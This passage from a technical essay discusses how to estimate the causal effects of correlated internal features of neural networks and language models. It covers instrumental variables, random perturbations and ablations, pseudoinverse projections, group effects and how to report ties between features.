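In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) propose a method closer to the joint estimator. A fruit fly's wiring diagram, or connectome, shows which neurons have synapses with which others, but not how strongly they affect one another in a living fly. To measure the strength of these effects, the researchers would drive a set of neurons with several lasers whose power varies randomly and independently.

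Let $z$ hold the lasers' power, $x$ the activity of the stimulated neurons and $y$ the activity of the recorded neurons one time step later. If each laser's power has variance 1, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x, z) = A, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(y, z) = BA,$$

where $A$ is the effect of the lasers on the stimulated neurons and $B$ is the effect of those neurons on the others. Dividing out $A$ gives $B$. This is two-stage least squares with several exposures, and it needs at least as many independent lasers as stimulated neurons.

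The exclusion assumption is easier to defend here than in a language model. The light acts on the brain only through neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein, and the design includes recording all of those neurons. Someone who adds noise to a language model's activation has no comparable guarantee that the noise acts only through the listed features.

In a simulation of two unconnected neurons that share a slowly drifting input, ordinary regression gave a positive effect no matter how much data was used, while the instrument estimate converged to the correct value of zero. Pospisil and colleagues then simulated the whole brain of 121,327 neurons, stimulating one neuron and recording the rest. The estimates were right on average but very noisy. Most of the error came from unconnected pairs, because only about 0.01% of pairs are connected.

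They reduced the noise by using the wiring diagram as a *prior*, a starting guess that the data can override. The guess for each pair was proportional to its number of synapses, with a negative sign for inhibitory synapses. The method pulled estimates for unconnected pairs strongly towards zero and estimates for connected pairs weakly towards their guesses. This cut the squared error at least tenfold at every sample size. The prior had an advantage in this simulation because the researchers drew the true effects from much the same distribution. In a separate check with a completely wrong prior, the estimates still converged on the correct values, given enough data.

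A prior helps less with collinear features, because it has the most influence where the data are weakest. In the earlier example with a cosine of 0.9, where only formal tone had an effect, a prior of zero for both features can cause the same error as noisy measurements. If the prior adds 0.1 to the diagonal of the regression matrix, legal subject matter again gets a false effect of 0.09. The fly prior works because it includes specific knowledge of which pairs have no connection. A comparable prior for hedging would have to come from independent evidence that one of the two features does not matter.

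Real neurons respond nonlinearly, so Pospisil and colleagues also simulated spiking neurons. In the simulation, the estimates converged on the *Jacobian*, the table of how fast each neuron's next state changes with each neuron's current voltage. They recommend weak stimulation, because strong stimulation averages the Jacobian over more states. They cannot compute the Jacobian of a living fly directly, whereas an experimenter with a language model's weights can compute the model's.

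The study uses eigenvectors to decide which neurons to stimulate first, not to compress correlated instruments. It ranks patterns in the wiring diagram by how strongly they should affect the whole brain. The ten strongest patterns average around 50 neurons each. Nobody has yet combined the necessary imaging and stimulation in a live fly, so these results, like those of Lepperød and colleagues, come only from simulations.

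### Regression on random ablations

In artificial networks, the closest large experiment is COAR, short for "component attribution via regression", which Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) introduced in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. A component here is a small part of the network, such as an attention head or a convolutional filter, which detects a local pattern in an image. The method has three steps:

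1. Choose a random 5% or 10% of the components and set their weights to zero.
2. Run the network on one example and record the logit for the correct answer minus the highest logit for a wrong one.
3. Repeat many times, then regress that margin on the list of which components were intact.

Each component's coefficient estimates its contribution to the margin. In an image classifier with 22,720 filters, Shah and colleagues used 100,000 random ablations to estimate the coefficients, which then predicted the results of new ablations with an average correlation of 0.65. Adding up the effects of ablating one component at a time gave a correlation of only 0.34, probably because each test removed over 1,100 filters together, and a filter's effect can change when many others are missing. Even a correlation of 0.65 explains only about 42% of the variance.

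COAR resembles the instrument method, but it randomizes the treatment directly. The experimenter ablates randomly chosen components and measures the effect on the output. There is no first stage because the random draw determines the treatment. The exclusion assumption is also unnecessary, because if zeroing a filter pushes the network into an unnatural state, Shah and colleagues count that as part of the effect they are estimating.

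The same distinction applies in a drug trial. Randomly assigning a drug lets researchers measure its effect on heart disease. To conclude that the drug works by lowering cholesterol, they also have to use the assignment as an instrument for cholesterol, and exclusion has to hold, meaning that the assignment affects heart disease only through cholesterol. COAR likewise measures the effect of removing a filter but doesn't identify which feature was responsible. In instrumental-variable terms, it estimates the reduced form.

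Someone could add the missing stage by recording formal tone and legal subject matter during the same ablations. The ablations would be nearly uncorrelated, so pruning them or reducing them to principal components would make little difference. But a filter or an attention head usually affects many things besides two chosen features, so it would be hard to believe the exclusion assumption that ablating it changes the outcome only through those features.

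### A first stage without a second

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured the part that COAR leaves out. They wanted to predict how a steering vector would change the features of Gemma 2 2B. They took 50,000 writing directions from a large SAE, steered the model with each, and recorded the average change in the 16,384 features of a smaller SAE. They then fitted a linear map,

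$$\hat y = xM + b,$$

from the steering vector $x$ to the changes in the features. This is in effect a first stage. There is no second stage because they did not ask which of the features caused a behaviour.

The steering vectors were also a fixed collection rather than random draws, and each had its own dose, chosen to raise the model's prediction loss by the same amount. The regression treats all the vectors as having length 1, so $M$ does not give the response per unit of perturbation. This need not bias an instrument estimate if the behaviour is measured in the same runs, because a smaller dose shrinks the changes in the features and in the behaviour together.

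A more serious obstacle is where they measured the features. They let the steered model write text, fed that text back through the model, and read the features from it. For example, one SAE feature responds to months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write years, so the features that changed most included those for the digits of years, while the month feature was not among the top ten. This method is good for finding out what steering does to the text, but it measures the features too late for them to serve as exposures. If steering makes the model hedge, features that respond to hedged text will become more active when the reply is fed back through the model, and a second stage would treat a consequence of the hedging as its cause. An experimenter should read the exposures during the original run, before the model writes the words to be scored.

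The constant $b$ captures changes that occur whatever the direction of steering. Its largest entries belong mostly to features that are active on a large share of all text. Pairing each steering vector with its reverse would cancel the changes that $b$ captures.

Chalnev and colleagues also tried to invert the map to find a vector that would change one feature without changing the others. Over nine topics, these vectors averaged 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both staying on topic and coherence. A simpler method, which uses the target feature's own column of $M$ and ignores the other features, scored 0.36. The inversion required controlling 16,384 features with 2,304 numbers, which is generally impossible, and it amplified errors in the estimated map. Perturbations aimed at a contrast also rely on an inverse, but controlling two features is a much easier problem, at least when their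 responses are not nearly proportional.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers mostly used the linear map to control models. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) reuses it to design steering vectors that produce a chosen set of feature changes. According to *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), many recent methods instead build vectors for a particular task by comparing SAE features between contrasting datasets. Both approaches can steer a model without identifying which of two correlated features produces an effect.

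Researchers also continued to use regression on random ablations, but they ablated parts of the input. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that fitting a separate regression for every example can take too much compute, and learns one that works across examples. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) does something similar for regions of an image, with only 32 random ablations per training example.

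Several studies use random directions as controls. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steers a model between languages and compares the result with random vectors of the same length, to check that the effect is not just a response to noise. The comparison treats each random vector's small overlap with the language direction as zero, whereas an instrument analysis would record that overlap for every draw and use it to estimate the effect. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) uses randomly chosen active SAE features as controls in multiple-choice tests. The selected features changed the answers' scores more than the controls did, but the direction of the effect varied with the steering method, the prompt template and the order of the answers.

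*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) studies how language models represent the sentence structures that verbs tend to take. It uses principal components to reduce the number of dimensions before an edit, as a practical way to stabilize the edit, but does not use them to combine instruments. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) pairs SAE features with estimators from econometrics, but it uses the features to adjust for confounding in collections of text, not to explain a model.

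Interest in the underlying problem is growing. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that common editing methods do not address whether a steering direction is unique. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions its causal claims require, although six discussed them in part. An audit of 30 papers had the same result, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic details, so it provides little evidence about the papers' main text. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to state their assumptions routinely, but they explicitly do not propose importing instrumental variables.

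### A test with known answers

An experimenter could first try the full procedure on a small network whose true effects they know. In this first version, the experimenter should set the later layers by hand, because a model trained on data with planted effects might learn to use legal subject matter as a stand-in for formal tone.

Let the activation have 64 numbers, and plant two features whose reading directions have a cosine of 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99. One has an effect of 0.4 on the output and the other has none. Each simulated study would use 1,000 runs, with the same average squared perturbation length, for each of these methods:

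- isotropic draws;
- draws that imitate natural activations, with the components of the perturbation pruned at a correlation of 0.6;
- the same natural draws, compressed into principal components with the 99% and 99.9% rules;
- draws aimed at the contrast, which move the two readings independently.

The experimenter should record the features one layer after the perturbation, so that the analysis has to estimate their responses. Otherwise a direct regression on the readings would make pruning and principal components unnecessary.

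The main measures would be the error in the estimated difference between the two effects and the *false-credit rate*, the share of studies whose 95% interval for the inactive feature's effect excludes zero. The share of studies that detect the real effect also matters, because a method whose estimates were always near zero would never give false credit. With 1,000 simulated studies per setting, a false-credit rate of 5% would typically vary by about 0.7 percentage points by chance.

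The earlier formulas predict some of the results. The table assumes exact readings, an average squared perturbation length of 1 and output noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the last row, an unlisted feature also has an effect of 0.2. Its reading direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the inactive feature's reading direction and 0 with the active feature's.

| Setting | Isotropic: real effect detected | Isotropic: false credit | Aimed: real effect detected | Aimed: false credit |
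|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine 0.5 | 78% | 5% | over 99% | 5% |
| Cosine 0.9 | 28% | 5% | over 99% | 5% |
| Cosine 0.99 | 7% | 5% | 71% | 5% |
| Cosine 0.9, with an unlisted feature | 18% | 6.5% | over 99% | 54% |

Aimed draws perform much better than isotropic draws when exclusion holds, but much worse when it fails. The unlisted feature biases both methods by the same amount, giving the inactive feature an apparent effect of about 0.11. Isotropic draws are too imprecise to detect this false effect in most studies, whereas aimed draws estimate it precisely. A test without an unlisted feature would therefore make aimed draws look safer than they are.

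For the natural draws, the experimenter should vary how much of the weighted variance lies along the contrast, so that the component rules keep the contrast in some settings and discard it in others. Even when the contrast is discarded, the regression may still return two separate effects, because noise in the estimated responses can make proportional features look distinct. The false-credit rate would measure how often that happens.

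A second version should use reading directions estimated from data. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars* why this could change the ranking of the methods. An ordinary least-squares probe gives a large weight to any direction in which activations hardly vary but happen to correlate slightly with the target. In a small transformer, such a probe predicted its target almost perfectly, but editing activations along its direction barely changed the output. A ridge regression probe, which penalizes large weights, predicted the target less accurately, but the error after an edit was about a hundred times smaller.

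Suppose a feature is the first number in the activation and has an effect of 1, and the network ignores the second number. The probe's direction is $(1, 10)$ because the second number hardly varies in real text. Isotropic noise changes the probe's reading mostly through the second number, so the estimated effect is 1/101, or about 0.01. An aimed draw along the probe's direction gives the same estimate. If natural draws have a variance of 1 in the first number and 0.0001 in the second, the estimate is 0.99. Imitating real activations could protect against a bad probe, even though it makes collinear features harder to separate.

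The transformer that Emneby and colleagues studied would also suit a third version of the experiment, with a trained network. It predicts symbols from a process with three hidden states, and its activations represent a belief about which state the process is in. The states are symmetric, so the correct probability of the first symbol rises by about 0.66 per unit of belief in the first state, however the remaining belief is divided between the other two. The beliefs in the first and second states have a correlation of −0.5 because all three beliefs must sum to one. A joint analysis of those two beliefs should therefore find a large effect for the first and none for the second. The network only approximates the correct rule, so the experimenter should first check its predictions against that rule. If they match closely but the analysis still finds a clear effect for the second belief, the likely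 causes are an inaccurate direction for reading a belief from the activations or perturbations that affect the predictions without changing the beliefs.

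## What can be reported when features cannot be separated

Some experiments will not separate formal tone from legal subject matter. The perturbations may move both in nearly the same proportion every time, or there may be fewer independent perturbations than features. The second problem arises when the experimenter can only switch a few ready-made steering vectors on and off, or when the list of features is very long. For example, if the experimenter reads 16,384 features linearly from an activation of 2,304 numbers, perturbations can move them in at most 2,304 independent ways. Experiments with either problem still support conclusions about combinations or groups of features.

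### What too few perturbations determine

Ailer and colleagues studied experiments with fewer instruments than exposures, where the matrix in the two-stage formula has no inverse. They use the *Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse* instead, which inverts the matrix along the directions where it is nonzero and gives zero along the rest. In the notation used here,

$$\hat\theta = (WCW^\top)^{+}\,WCg.$$

If exclusion holds and the effects are linear, the result is $P\theta$, the projection of the true effects $\theta$ onto the *instrumented subspace*. This subspace contains every combination of feature changes that the perturbations can produce. Any part of $\theta$ perpendicular to it does not affect the data.

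Suppose the experimenter has a single perturbation, which raises both readings by 1 per unit. Formal tone raises hedging by 1 and legal subject matter has no effect. Then

$$\hat\theta = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}^{+}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The estimate would be the same if legal subject matter had the whole effect, or if formal tone had an effect of 3 and legal subject matter −2. The data establish only that $\theta_F + \theta_L = 1$. Of all the pairs that satisfy this equation, the pseudoinverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. That pair is an even split whichever feature is responsible, so the split is not evidence that the two features are equally responsible.

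The split even depends on the units. If the experimenter doubles the numbers on the scale for legal subject matter, the perturbation raises that reading by 2, and the estimates become 0.2 for formal tone and 0.4 for legal subject matter. In the calculation, formal tone now accounts for 0.2 of the total rise in hedging and legal subject matter for 0.8, although nothing in the network has changed.

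Ailer and colleagues warn that a feature's entry in the projection can be zero when its effect is not, and vice versa. The entry can also have the wrong sign. Suppose the perturbation raises formal tone by 1 and legal subject matter by 2, and their true effects on hedging are 1 and −0.4 per unit. Hedging rises by 0.2, and the estimated effects are 0.04 and 0.08, so legal subject matter appears to increase hedging when it actually reduces it. With the list of 16,384 features, the projection would assign each feature, on average, 14% of its own effect, even if the experimenter used all 2,304 directions.

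The experimenter should therefore report the combination: a push that raised both readings by 1 raised hedging by 1.

Some individual effects may still be recoverable. Ailer and colleagues show that the data determine the effect of feature $i$ if $Pe_i = e_i$, where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 for that feature and 0 for the others. For example, if a second perturbation moves only a third feature, the experimenter can estimate that feature's effect exactly but still cannot separate the effects of the other two.

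In practice the equality holds only approximately, so Ailer and colleagues use the cosine between $Pe_i$ and $e_i$. Their tolerance is loose enough that formal tone in the two-feature example, with a cosine of 0.71, would pass. Even at a cosine of 0.99, another feature with an effect of 1 could shift the estimate by up to 0.14.

Outside knowledge can put limits on the effects that fail this test. Ailer and colleagues derive a bound from the overall size of the effects, $\lVert\theta\rVert$:

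$$\left|\theta_i - (P\theta)_i\right| \le \sqrt{\lVert\theta\rVert^2 - \lVert P\theta\rVert^2}.$$

In the example, knowing that $\lVert\theta\rVert = 1$ would place each effect between −0.21 and 1.21. They estimate this size from observational data by assuming that confounders reach the exposures and the outcome as independent random mixtures of the same noise. This assumption is hard to believe for prompts, where topic and tone are related for good reasons. Knowing the signs of the effects would be more useful here, because if neither feature can reduce hedging, each effect must lie between 0 and 1.

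### Combining several experiments

A second experiment can narrow the possibilities, but averaging the two sets of estimates is a mistake. Suppose another perturbation raises formal tone by 1 and legal subject matter by 0.5. Hedging again rises by 1, and the pseudoinverse gives 0.8 for formal tone and 0.4 for legal subject matter. Averaging these with the first estimates gives 0.65 and 0.45, which fit neither experiment.

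Ailer and colleagues instead look for the smallest set of effects whose projections match every experiment. Here that means solving

$$\theta_F + \theta_L = 1, \qquad \theta_F + 0.5\,\theta_L = 1,$$

which gives the correct effects of 1 and 0. They prove that, with enough data, the combined answer is the one that a single experiment with all the instruments would have given. If the instruments together still cannot move every feature independently, that answer is a projection too.

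Combining experiments this way works only if the effects $\theta$ are the same in each one. In a network, the experimenter should use the same prompts in every experiment and keep the doses small, because a curved response would give each experiment a different $\theta$.

Ailer and colleagues also choose which instruments to try next. In simulations with 50 exposures and 30 instruments, they allowed six rounds of up to three instruments each. Choosing instruments unlike those already used gave smaller errors than choosing at random, and the final estimates were about as good as those from using all 30 at once. They designed the simulations so that the instruments could recover the full effect, which real experiments may not allow. But an experimenter with a network can measure how a candidate perturbation moves the features before collecting any hedging scores, and so pick one that moves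 them in a new direction.

Under stronger assumptions, a single instrument can be enough to recover the split. Tramontano, Kivva and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Causal Effect Identification in LiNGAM Models with Latent Confounders* for linear models with a known causal diagram and independent, non-Gaussian noise. When the noise is Gaussian, the covariances contain all the information in the data. Other distributions have further properties, such as skewness, which supply extra equations. *Causal Effect Identification in lvLiNGAM from Higher-Order Cumulants* (2025) shows how to recover the effects from a limited number of these properties.

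This is a poor fit for perturbation experiments. Subtracting paired runs leaves no noise in linear readings, so the experimenter would have to use the natural variation between prompts. The result would then depend on a linear model of how topic, tone and everything else in a prompt affect hedging, and random perturbations were meant to avoid the need for such a model. The result would also depend on the diagram. Tramontano and colleagues show that, without it, a rival model in which the instrument affects the outcome directly fits the data equally well.

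### Estimating the effect of a group

When many features overlap, a list of the combinations that the data determine may be hard to interpret. One can instead merge related features and estimate one effect for each group. *Sparse dimensionality reduction approaches in Mendelian randomisation with highly correlated exposures* (Karageorgiou et al., 2023) does this for 97 blood-fat measurements, using 148 genetic variants to study their effects on coronary heart disease.

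Sixty-six of the measurements had a statistically convincing association with the disease when tested one at a time. When the researchers analyzed those 66 jointly, the conditional F-statistics averaged 0.81 and none reached 2.2. Only apolipoprotein B still had a clear effect, and the estimate for another measurement changed sign. Using a method designed to tolerate weak instruments, the researchers found no clear effect for any of the 97 measurements.

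They then applied principal components to the traits. This differs from compressing the instruments, as in the earlier comparison with pruning. If each row of $\hat\beta_X$ is a variant and each column a trait, the two operations are

$$V^\top\hat\beta_X \quad\text{(combines variants)}, \qquad \hat\beta_X A \quad\text{(combines traits)}.$$

Combining variants leaves a separate effect to estimate for every trait, whereas combining traits leaves only one per component, so the analysis can then test which group of traits matters but not which individual trait.

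In ordinary principal component analysis, every trait has some weight in every component, which makes the groups hard to name. Sparse methods set many of the weights to zero. Karageorgiou and colleagues' preferred version produced six components. One consisted mainly of low- and intermediate-density lipoproteins, another of very-low-density lipoproteins, and two others split the high-density lipoproteins (HDL) by size. The first two raised the risk of heart disease, and the component for small and medium HDL lowered it. All six components had F-statistics above 10.

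But the groups depended on the method. A different sparse method gave 70 of the 97 measurements zero weight. It also found no clear effect for its low-density lipoprotein component, even though these lipoproteins are a well-established cause of heart disease.

In a small simulation with six exposures in two blocks, only the first block affected the outcome. When the conditional F-statistics were low, both kinds of components detected real effects more often than the joint analysis of individual exposures, but they also gave more false positives. The joint analysis did better as the instruments became stronger.

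In larger simulations with five to eight blocks, Karageorgiou and colleagues scored each method on how well it identified the individual exposures that had an effect. They counted an exposure as selected if it had an above-average weight in a component with a significant effect. The joint analysis had an AUROC of 0.712. Ordinary principal components had an AUROC of 0.560, little better than chance, and in the median simulation they selected every exposure that had no effect. Two sparse methods did best, but the preferred one became less accurate as the share of inactive exposures within a block rose from 20% to 80%.

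This happens because the components depend only on how the variants move the traits, not on which traits affect the outcome. A single trait that affects the outcome can therefore make its whole block appear to affect it. Karageorgiou and colleagues recommend testing groups first and then running a joint analysis within any group that affects the outcome.

Suppose a group's score in a network is the average of the readings for formal tone and legal subject matter. The first perturbation above raises both that score and hedging by 1, so the group has an effect of 1. This result is correct and useful, provided readers do not take it to mean that both features matter. An effect of zero also does not mean that neither feature matters. If formal tone raises hedging by 0.4 and legal subject matter lowers it by 0.4, the group has no effect although each feature does.

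The experimenter should group the features by how they respond to perturbations, and should do this before looking at the hedging scores. Co-occurrence in text is the wrong criterion because perturbations can sometimes separate features that nearly always appear together.

### Reporting a tie

Readers often want a ranking of features. Caraker and colleagues prove that correlated features can make a satisfactory ranking impossible. Their setting is a collection of models trained on the same data with different random seeds, each with its own importance score for every input feature. They define three properties:

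- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's score for the first is higher.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model.
- It is *complete* if it orders every pair of features.

No ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if one trained model relies more on feature A and another relies more on feature B. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say A. A stable ranking then puts A first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second.

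Caraker and colleagues argue that correlated features make such pairs of models likely, because a model can make much the same predictions from either feature. They trained 50 tree-based models on a breast cancer dataset and scored the features with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. Two measurements of the size of cell nuclei, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped at a rate of 48%, close to the maximum of 50%. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its order flipped at a rate of only 2%, so correlated features flip often only if they are also similarly important.

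In neural networks trained on the same data, 87% of feature pairs flipped at a rate above 10%, compared with 37% for the tree-based models. Errors in computing the scores explained little of the flipping. When the researchers recomputed the scores for one fixed network, only 11% of pairs flipped that often.

One proposal is to average the scores over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie when the average difference is not statistically clear. For perimeter and area, averaging 25 models still left a flip rate of 30%. The rate fell to zero with 50, but only 50 models had been trained, so this may just mean that there was only one average to compute.

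The theorem allows attribution inside one fixed model. The contradiction requires two models that disagree, and Caraker and colleagues list as an exception a procedure that always yields the same model. If formal tone has an effect of 0.4 in a particular network and legal subject matter 0.3, formal tone ranks first in that network, even if their reading directions have a cosine of 0.99. Collinearity only makes this order harder to establish.

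The theorem applies when someone generalises from one network to others trained in the same way. The same reasoning covers different measurements of one network. If SAEs trained from two random seeds produce opposite feature rankings, no single ranking can be faithful to both.

Within a fixed model, a tie can also reflect a lack of data. Suppose perturbations move both readings by similar amounts, with a correlation of 0.99. The standard error of the difference between the two effects is then about 14 times that of their sum. An experimenter might find:

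| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the effects | 0.40 | 0.38 to 0.42 |
| Formal tone | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.39 |
| Legal subject matter | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.29 |
| Formal tone minus legal subject matter | 0.10 | −0.18 to 0.38 |

Both features appear to raise hedging, but the data do not show which raises it more. Calling this a tie is reasonable if the report includes the last row. An interval of −0.01 to 0.01 would also be a tie, but the effects would then be nearly equal, whereas here one could be several times the other. Caraker and colleagues suggest describing tied features as "interchangeable contributors". That wording suits an average over retrained models better than a single network, where changing one feature may have a much larger effect than changing the other.

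Tied features cannot always be sorted into separate groups. If three features have effects of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and the experiment can detect only differences above 0.07, the middle feature ties with both of the others, but they do not tie with each other. The experimenter should then report the pairwise differences instead of tied groups.

### Choosing a report

Each kind of report allows a different conclusion:

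| Report | What a reader may conclude | What a reader may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Combined effect | Raising both readings by 1 raises hedging by 1 | Each feature is responsible for half |
| Group effect | Raising the group's score changes hedging | Every member matters or, if the effect is zero, none does |
| Tie | The data do not establish which effect is larger | The effects are equal |

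The conditional F-statistic can guide the choice. The experimenter can measure it in a pilot that records the features but not the hedging scores, so that the results cannot influence the decision:

1. If some weighted combination of the readings never changes, report the combinations that do change, together with any individual effects that pass the projection test.
2. If every combination changes but a feature's conditional F-statistic is below about 10, try perturbations aimed at the contrast. If the statistic stays low, merge the feature with those it follows and recompute the statistic for the groups.
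3. If every conditional F-statistic is above about 10, report separate effects with their intervals, and a tie wherever the interval for a difference includes zero.

Linear readings in paired runs have no first-stage noise, so the threshold of 10 is not useful for them. The experimenter should instead estimate in advance how precisely the planned runs will measure the difference between the two effects. If the runs could not detect a difference large enough to matter, and more runs are not feasible, the group effect is the better main result.

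A high conditional F-statistic does not show that exclusion holds. If exclusion is violated, changing what is reported does not fix the problem, but it can distort a coarse report less than a detailed one. In the earlier example, where the feature for the user's stakes was unmeasured, the combined effect would have been nearly right, but a ranking would have put the wrong feature first.
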